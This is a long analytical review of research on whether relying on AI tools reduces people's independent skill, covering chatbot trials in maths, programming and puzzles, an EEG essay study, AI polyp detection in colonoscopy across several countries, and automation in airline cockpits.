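*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials of withdrawing AI help, with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first trial, everyone got fifteen fraction problems, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to problems like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). About half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot for the first twelve. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues used skipping as a measure of giving up.

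The second trial repeated the first with a better design. The third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. It had five questions before the chatbot was removed and three after. People given the chatbot did better while they had it. The table gives the results for the final problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
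|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first trial is unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues chose whom to analyse. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The comparison group therefore lost far more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

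This flaw could in principle explain the whole result. If everyone the researchers removed had scored zero on the final problems, the full groups would have averaged about 55% with AI and 54% without. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the 17-point gap is weak evidence.

Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem themselves and fixed it in the second trial. Everyone did three easy problems before anyone had a chatbot, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time they excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a side panel showing solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the final problems so that both groups lost something from the screen.

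The gap shrank to 6 points (0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.45). It was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24). In the reading trial, which also used a pretest, both differences were clear. The evidence that people do worse after losing the chatbot is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more often, which comes mainly from the reading trial.

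For fractions, the best estimate of the skilling effect is −6 points, but this doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The comparison group had just done eleven problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they may have done better at the end because they had practised more. The other group may also have tried less hard. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and someone who has just had a chatbot do the work may see little reason to multiply fractions by hand.

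Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone then feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The trials did not test either idea. They also did not test anyone after the session ended, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

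After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the chatbot group how they had used it. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group (77%). People who had asked for answers also skipped more often (13% compared with 5%).

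The comparison doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people's skill, because the participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. People who ask for hints may be more interested in fractions, or more conscientious, than people who ask for answers. Liu and colleagues accept that the comparison is not necessarily causal. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a poor measure of how hard someone will try on a difficult one.

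The people who never used the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the comparison group. Neither group used AI at any point, so the chatbot's help can hardly explain the difference. There were only 37 of them, but people who ignore a free chatbot probably differ from the average participant in ways that the pretest missed, and the same may be true of people who ask it only for hints. This is a good reason to doubt comparisons between people who chose how to use the chatbot. To find out whether hints and answers have different effects, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot that gives only hints or one that gives answers.

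### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

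The programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who had not scored 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Shen and Tamkin found no significant time saving, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

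The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This skill matters for supervising AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says it studies the subject because people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

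The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, a rough calculation gives a plausible range from about 0.2 to 1.3. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and as with the hints, participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

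In any online trial of this kind, participants assigned to work without AI could use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI did so, and in the second about 25% did despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help. Any who did could have made the gap between groups look larger or smaller, depending on their group and when they cheated.

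The programmers learned less about Trio than they would have without AI help, but they did not get worse at anything they could do before, so this is a failure to acquire a skill rather than deskilling.

### A chatbot and a tutor in maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in their maths lessons. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions designed to protect learning. A third group had no AI. The experiment covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, so the students had far more exposure than people in a single online session.

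Both programs greatly improved students' results on practice problems. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports improvements of 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. But when the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. This is a relative difference, so it is not comparable with the 17-point gap among the programmers. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm.

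PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied GPT Base's answers, including flawed ones, without fully understanding them. The students also misjudged how much they had learned, which is a problem for any plan that relies on people to notice their own loss of skill and practise more.

Both groups had AI and were randomly assigned a version, so the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is much better evidence about design than the comparison of hints with answers. But GPT Tutor's large advantage during practice did not lead to a similar advantage later, when its students did about as well as they would have without AI.

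### Logic puzzles at two prices

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of asking for help. Participants used clues to put six objects in order, first without help, then for twenty minutes in which some could ask for it, then without help again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. A request for help revealed the correct place of one object and cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group could get no help. The final analysis covered 124 people.

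In the last phase, the three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but people who had earlier had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. Wu and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into the number of objects correctly placed per minute. This rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help.

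All three groups therefore improved, and those with cheap help may have improved more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement is weak, because the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). Also, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which would dilute any effect of having it available.

Wu and colleagues found that participants who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill. The number of requests made no difference after controlling for initial ability and independent effort. The researchers did not randomise effort, so the people who worked longer alone may have been better learners anyway. Still, the result suggests that how long a recruiter thinks before looking at the score is more useful to measure than how often the recruiter opens the software.

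### The essay-writing study

In a much-debated study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. They divided the participants into three equal groups, which used ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Electrodes on the scalp picked up electrical signals, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning statistical links between signals at different points on the scalp. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays, and after the first session 83% of them could not quote accurately from what they had just written.

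Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* explains that 18 of the participants switched groups for a fourth session and wrote about a topic they had covered before. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the effects did not fully disappear and described the downside of relying on AI as an accumulating "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, welcomed the study but found serious problems with it. By their calculation, it needed about 159 participants. The original paper ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how it corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce by chance. It counted the connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't show how strongly anyone's brain was working. It also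 gave contradictory accounts of the fourth session. In the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion they quoted less accurately.

Stanković and colleagues also noticed that people who relied on the search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tool. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's underlying idea of knowledge is flawed, as well as its technique.

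The study provides little evidence on whether AI weakens judgement, because the only session that took ChatGPT away involved 18 people in two groups. The quotation result is not surprising, because people who let ChatGPT write their sentences had less reason to remember them. A person can also forget the wording of an essay and still understand its argument.

In June 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a journal was investigating another paper on how generative AI affects thinking, after a critic wrote that its results "appear to be mathematically impossible" (*Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, 2026).

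### Help that left people better at working alone

People sometimes learn more with AI help than without it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% without help. The gain with ChatGPT's help was also larger than the gain with the tutors' help, but that difference could have been due to chance.

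This looks like the opposite of the result in the fraction trials, but the comparison groups differed. People without AI in the fraction trials saw the correct solution after each mistake, while the comparison group here had no help. A worked solution probably teaches more than no help, but less than solving the problem and then checking the answer.

An AI can also comment on work a person has already done. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a synthesis of randomised trials, describes a trial with 968 participants who practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. This is one of the few trials of a skill that involves dealing with people. A recruiter could practise interviews or rejection letters in the same way.

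The results for GPT Tutor, the empathy trial and the programmers who fixed their own errors fit the explanation that people learn when they do the work and do not learn when the AI does it. But nobody has directly established that this division of work explains the results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that the trials randomised which program or feedback people got, not how they thought while using it.

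Sometimes AI has no lasting effect on what people can do. Shen and Tamkin mention an earlier study in which consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI, but not once it was taken away. Older tools give some grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think chatbots could have a different effect, because students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can do that for them.

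### Deciding before seeing the advice

If independent effort builds skill, one way to protect that effort is to ask people for their own decision before showing them the program's. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment with this design. Participants made eight financial decisions, and for each one they chose an option, saw either the AI's advice or the message "No advice available", and then confirmed or changed their choice. The researchers varied the advice in the first six decisions and measured how readily people accepted it in the last two.

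That experiment tested whether people accept advice, not whether they became better or worse at choosing alone. But employers could use its design, because each first choice records what the person would have done without advice on that case. If a firm made recruiters mark each application "interview" or "reject" before seeing the score, it could track their unaided judgement for years without switching the software off. The record would be imperfect, because recruiters who know that a score is coming may not try very hard.

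Wu and colleagues also suggest requiring a first attempt, or delaying help, so that people do some reasoning first. Both ideas fit their finding about independent effort, but their experiment tested neither. To test them properly, researchers would randomly assign some people to decide first and others to see the advice at once, then take the advice away from everyone.

### How far the results reach

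People in the withdrawal trials mostly had AI for minutes. Liu and colleagues' online sessions lasted about 15 minutes in total, the programmers had 35 minutes, and the puzzle-solvers had help for 20. The maths lessons are the main exception. The maths students, programmers and puzzle-solvers were all still learning their subjects. The adults who did fractions had presumably learned them at school, but few would have needed them recently. None of these trials gave experts an AI for their daily work for a year and then removed it.

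Most of the tasks also had one right answer, which the researchers could show participants within seconds. Recruiters get much slower and less complete feedback on their hiring decisions, so working unaided may help them less than it helped people solving fraction problems.

Most experiments on decisions about people, including the trial in Dane County and the one with recruiters, keep the program present. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes another, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same face. In the earlier studies it reviews, people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone. That finding can help in deciding whether to have a human check at a border, for example, but it does not show whether the people checking would get worse at recognising faces.

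AI tools have also changed since these trials, most of which used a chat assistant that only responded to questions. Shen and Tamkin noticed people rereading the instructions and rewording their questions before sending them, and thought this effort helped them learn. They expect AI agents, which can carry out a whole task with little prompting, to reduce learning more.

The short sessions could overstate or understate the lasting effects of relying on AI. A fifteen-minute trial may capture a good deal of annoyance at losing a chatbot, which ought to wear off quickly, and almost no forgetting, because an established skill may take months to fade.

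## Doctors who used AI in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work where researchers have tested experienced professionals without AI after they had used it on the job for months. A doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while searching the lining for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over years, so the doctor removes them.

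A doctor can miss a polyp because it never comes into view or because the doctor does not recognise it on the screen. Detection software helps only with recognition. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses the video during the examination and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether the box marks a real growth. This is decision support, but the doctor can still see and search the whole picture, unlike the recruiter, who never sees most of the applications.

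The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients has a rate of 25%, however many each of the 50 had. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after the examination. But older people and men have more adenomas, so a fall in the rate may mean that the doctor is missing more or that the patients had fewer adenomas.

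The software usually raises the detection rate in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. But a doctor who gets used to the boxes may find fewer adenomas than before when the software is off.

### Three months in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the centres' records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction,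 to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

Before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between patients, Budzyń and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean that the odds of finding an adenoma had not changed. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

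If the fall is real, forgetting is an unlikely cause. Nearly half of the later examinations in the study took place without AI, and doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months while getting that much practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. A habit of waiting for the software's green box could persist when the software is off. Patients would be no better off than if the doctors had lost their skill, but the habit may be easier to reverse.

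### What else could explain the fall

Zhou thought it unclear whether everyone in the later group without AI had been randomised. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the trial assigned people who came for screening to AI or no AI according to the date, and that the equipment switched the software on or off automatically. The 1,443 patients in their analysis had come for diagnostic examinations, for reasons such as symptoms or follow-up, and got whichever setting applied that day. The doctors therefore could not save the software for difficult patients. But this makes only the comparison between AI days and other days fairer. The six-point fall is a difference between the months before and after the software arrived, and nobody randomised patients to those periods.

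The mix of patients may well have changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger than the earlier ones (a median of 59 years, compared with 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% compared with 38%), which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustment.

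The results from AI days give another reason for doubt. In the later months, with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, down from 28.4% before they ever used it. That difference could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02), but the rate should have risen. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a pooled analysis of 48 trials, estimates that ENDO-AID, the product used in Poland, multiplies the detection rate by 1.26. With patients like the earlier ones, the doctors should have reached about 36%. Perhaps they had come to search so carelessly that they did worse even with help. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been working faster, and neither would involve a loss of skill.

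The records did not include withdrawal times, the time a doctor spends drawing the camera back and inspecting the bowel, so they could not show how fast the doctors worked. Doctors who take longer tend to find more. If inspections were shorter, clinics may have been busier, or doctors may have trusted the software to catch whatever a quick look missed.

None of the study's secondary outcomes changed significantly, which critics can also cite. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071). That is a drop of about a fifth, the same as the drop in the detection rate, so it supports the main result more than it contradicts it. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. If the doctors did miss more, they probably missed mainly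 small growths. However, the numbers are so low that the confidence interval for advanced adenomas allows a rise or fall of nearly half.

The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression can explain why rates fell furthest at the best centres, but it does not easily explain why they fell at all four.

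Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the decrease "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in a later reply to letters about the study they called the result "hypothesis-generating". The second description fits the evidence better. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, likewise places the finding in a category for results from single studies or from designs open to confounding.

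Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute what it means in one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has almost the same title as the study. They argue that doctors who can rely on the boxes may put their effort into other things, such as exposing more of the bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. They recommend that hospitals record detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. The advice is sensible, but the Polish figures offer little sign that the doctors put any spare effort to good use. If they had, detection with AI should have been higher than before the software arrived.

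### Withdrawing the software in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was planned in advance and removed the AI software completely in its final phase. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

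Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. They used this measure instead of the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national quality registry uses the same measure because it does not require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
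| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so Pedersen and colleagues observed no deskilling. The detection rate rose for three of the six doctors and fell for the other three. The ratio adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients, and the mix of patients changed slightly. People under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer made up 11.4% of the experienced doctors' patients in the first phase and 8.0% in the last. Doctors find a polyp of this size in about half of such patients, but in only about a quarter of those who come with symptoms. The change in patients alone could account for most of the 1.1-point fall in the detection rate.

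However, the software had not helped the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it and did not use it effectively, and doctors who pay little attention to the boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them. The less experienced doctors are a better test of dependence, because they found clearly more polyps with the software. When they lost it, their detection rate did not fall below its starting point. It was 31.9% in the first phase and 36.3% in the last, but this rise was largely because three doctors who had started with below-average rates did 25 examinations or fewer each in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The ratio does not allow for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease.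 Both changes tend to raise the detection rate, so they could hide a small loss.

But less experienced doctors ought to get better with practice, and their examinations in the first and last phases were on average about 17 months apart. A result of no change could mean that the software had no effect on them, or that it held back an improvement they would otherwise have made. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it cannot show which happened. The Polish study had no such group either, so neither study gives a proper estimate of the skilling effect.

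### Can both results be right?

The two studies of experienced doctors started from almost the same detection rate, but they measured different things under different conditions.

| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway, experienced doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| When tested | While still using AI on other days | After AI had gone |
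| What counted | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The intervals for the two odds ratios overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts at 28%, an odds ratio in that range means a fall of roughly two to five points, so both studies are compatible with a real loss of that size. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a five-point rise with the software on, and the trial could easily have missed a fall of two or three points once the software was gone. If the two outcomes are treated as the same measure, a rough test of the difference between the odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. Chance might explain the disagreement, but other explanations are worth considering.

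One is the size of the polyps. AI mainly helps doctors find small growths. In Sánchez's figures from a randomised trial of 685 patients, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7% with the software, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Zhang, Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern among 17,604 patients at a Chinese hospital (*Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, 2026). Detection of the smallest adenomas rose slightly, while detection of those of 10 mm or more stayed at 4.9%. If doctors stop looking carefully for what the software usually finds, the growths they miss will mostly be very small. Of the Norwegian and Polish measures, only the Polish one would record that loss.

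This explanation also fits the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland, but it is incomplete. The less experienced Norwegian doctors gained almost eight points with the software on a measure that excluded the smallest polyps. If their detection of larger polyps could rise with the software, it could presumably also have fallen below the starting level once the software was removed. However, the doctors estimated polyp sizes by eye, so some of the polyps they counted were probably smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish loss was confined to tiny growths, it matters less to patients, because very few of those would ever have become cancer.

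Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. A loss of attention could have appeared in Poland but worn off in Norway during the months without AI. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know what will happen if the software fails one morning, and the Norwegian result to one that is thinking of cancelling its contract.

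### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A study from Japan makes the timing explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a hospital that had installed the software in half of its colonoscopy rooms. These doctors, like the Polish ones, kept switching between working with and without AI. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, leaving 4,712 for analysis, and used a running total to track whether each group of doctors' results were getting better or worse.

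The Japanese doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline over the three years. It rose among doctors whose rate had been at least 25% before the software arrived, and stayed about the same among those who had started lower. If using AI on some days made doctors careless on days without it, the Japanese doctors' rate should have fallen too.

But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that such learning could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, called the result reassuring but noted that it came from one hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team. The editorial also contrasted the result with a decline among Polish doctors, which it mistakenly described as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists". All 19 of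 those doctors were highly experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, describe a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data, where doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over, and more cancers, in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This harm would come from using the software, so a test of unaided skill would not detect it.

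Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 16 cancers in the AI group and 31 in the other. (They give the second figure as 1.8% of patients, but 31 out of 2,356 is 1.3%.) The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and the team thought AI would make little difference to finding anything so large. They concluded that the two groups of patients had probably differed in a way the matching missed. This is plausible, but it also weakens their own study. If patients with more disease tended to end up in the rooms without AI, the detection rate in those rooms partly reflected which patients were examined there.

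### Learning with the software

Orzeszko and colleagues, also in Poland, studied six new doctors, three trained with the software and three without it. They compared each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations without AI. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and hard to see, and spent about a minute longer on the inspection. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more thoroughly from the frequent alerts during training.

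If the software stopped beginners from acquiring the skill, we would expect the opposite result, and this was the same product that Budzyń and colleagues studied. But the study compared only three trainees with three others. Nobody randomised them, and doctors differ so much that one keen observer in the AI group could produce much of the gap. Having 6,000 patients makes each doctor's own rate more precise, but we still can't tell how other trainees would have performed.

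### The benefit while the software is on

The largest study measured the benefit of having the software, not what happens without it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 examinations at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. The agency chose facilities at random to receive the devices. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that got them and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities. The adjusted odds ratio for having the software was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28), and doctors benefited whether their initial detection rate was high or low.

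In the Polish study, doctors found fewer adenomas on AI days than they had before the software arrived. One possible explanation was that relying on the software had made them worse, even while it was helping them. The American doctors, as a group, showed no such decline.

Budzyń and colleagues also argued that earlier trials might exaggerate the benefit of AI. If the same doctors work with and without the software, and using it makes them less careful without it, the software will look better than it is. The American study largely avoids this problem because it compared against facilities that had not received the devices. It found a gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8 in the pooled trials that Zhou cites. The smaller gain is consistent with Budzyń and colleagues' argument, but the American doctors could leave the software off, which would also reduce the gain.

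A hospital could therefore accept the Polish estimate and still decide that the software is worth having. If its detection rate rose 4.9 points with the software on and fell 6 points with it off, it would find more adenomas overall as long as the software was off for less than about 45% of examinations. That figure is only a rough guide because it combines results from two very different groups of patients. It also counts every patient with an adenoma equally, however small the growth. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that cancer detection did not differ significantly between the American groups, and that the researchers had no data on polyp size. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against such software in 2025, because the evidence on cancer cases and deaths was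 so uncertain. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) reports that a large European trial of those outcomes is under way.

Dominitz and colleagues say it is undetermined whether deskilling occurred. They had no record of whether the software was on during each examination, so they could not identify the unaided ones. The Veterans Health Administration could have measured the effect by switching the software off for some weeks at a few of the 42 facilities that had it and comparing their doctors with those at the 97 that had never had it. But it has since used the results to justify buying the devices for all its facilities, so that comparison group no longer exists.

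## Longer records from aviation, accounting, navigation and the game of Go

Airline pilots, accountants and drivers relied on automation for years before AI reached the colonoscopy clinic. Their software takes over thinking they used to do themselves, though it doesn't make decisions about people. Some of them have since had to manage without it. Studies of these groups cover much more time than the experiments, but they are worse at separating cause from coincidence because nobody randomly assigned people to spend years with or without automation.

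### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots had nearly 18,000 hours of experience on average, almost three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the planned route, tracks the plane's position and directs it from one point to the next. Each pilot visited a NASA simulator once, for about five hours, and the researchers switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out instructions but gave no advice.

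Casner and colleagues expected some skills to last better than others. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They could still steer by instruments, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the plane's position. Airline pilots, however, never stop flying. Many can turn off the autopilot for practice, and all are supposed to check the computer's work.

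The pilots mostly flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. But on the way to the airport, they missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet both with the flight director and without it. The main exception was the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and two of 32 in the other.

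They had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. None of them ever practised this.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
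| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots still knew how to work the old equipment. They made mistakes by failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to keep a mental picture of the plane's position and constantly update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

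The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced three faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but five did not compare a faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 came close to a stall, and half set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in recent training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, Bainbridge was right that training should teach general strategies.

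An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues therefore suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills. But with 16 pilots, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it may arise because some pilots are less attentive with or without a computer.

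The study's main weakness is that it tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group. All 16 said they had received considerable training in navigating by beacon, so they had probably once been better at it, but nobody had measured how much better. Losing all reliable airspeed readings may be hard for any pilot, even one who has never flown with much automation. The error rates also overstate the danger on a real flight, where the other pilot would speak up.

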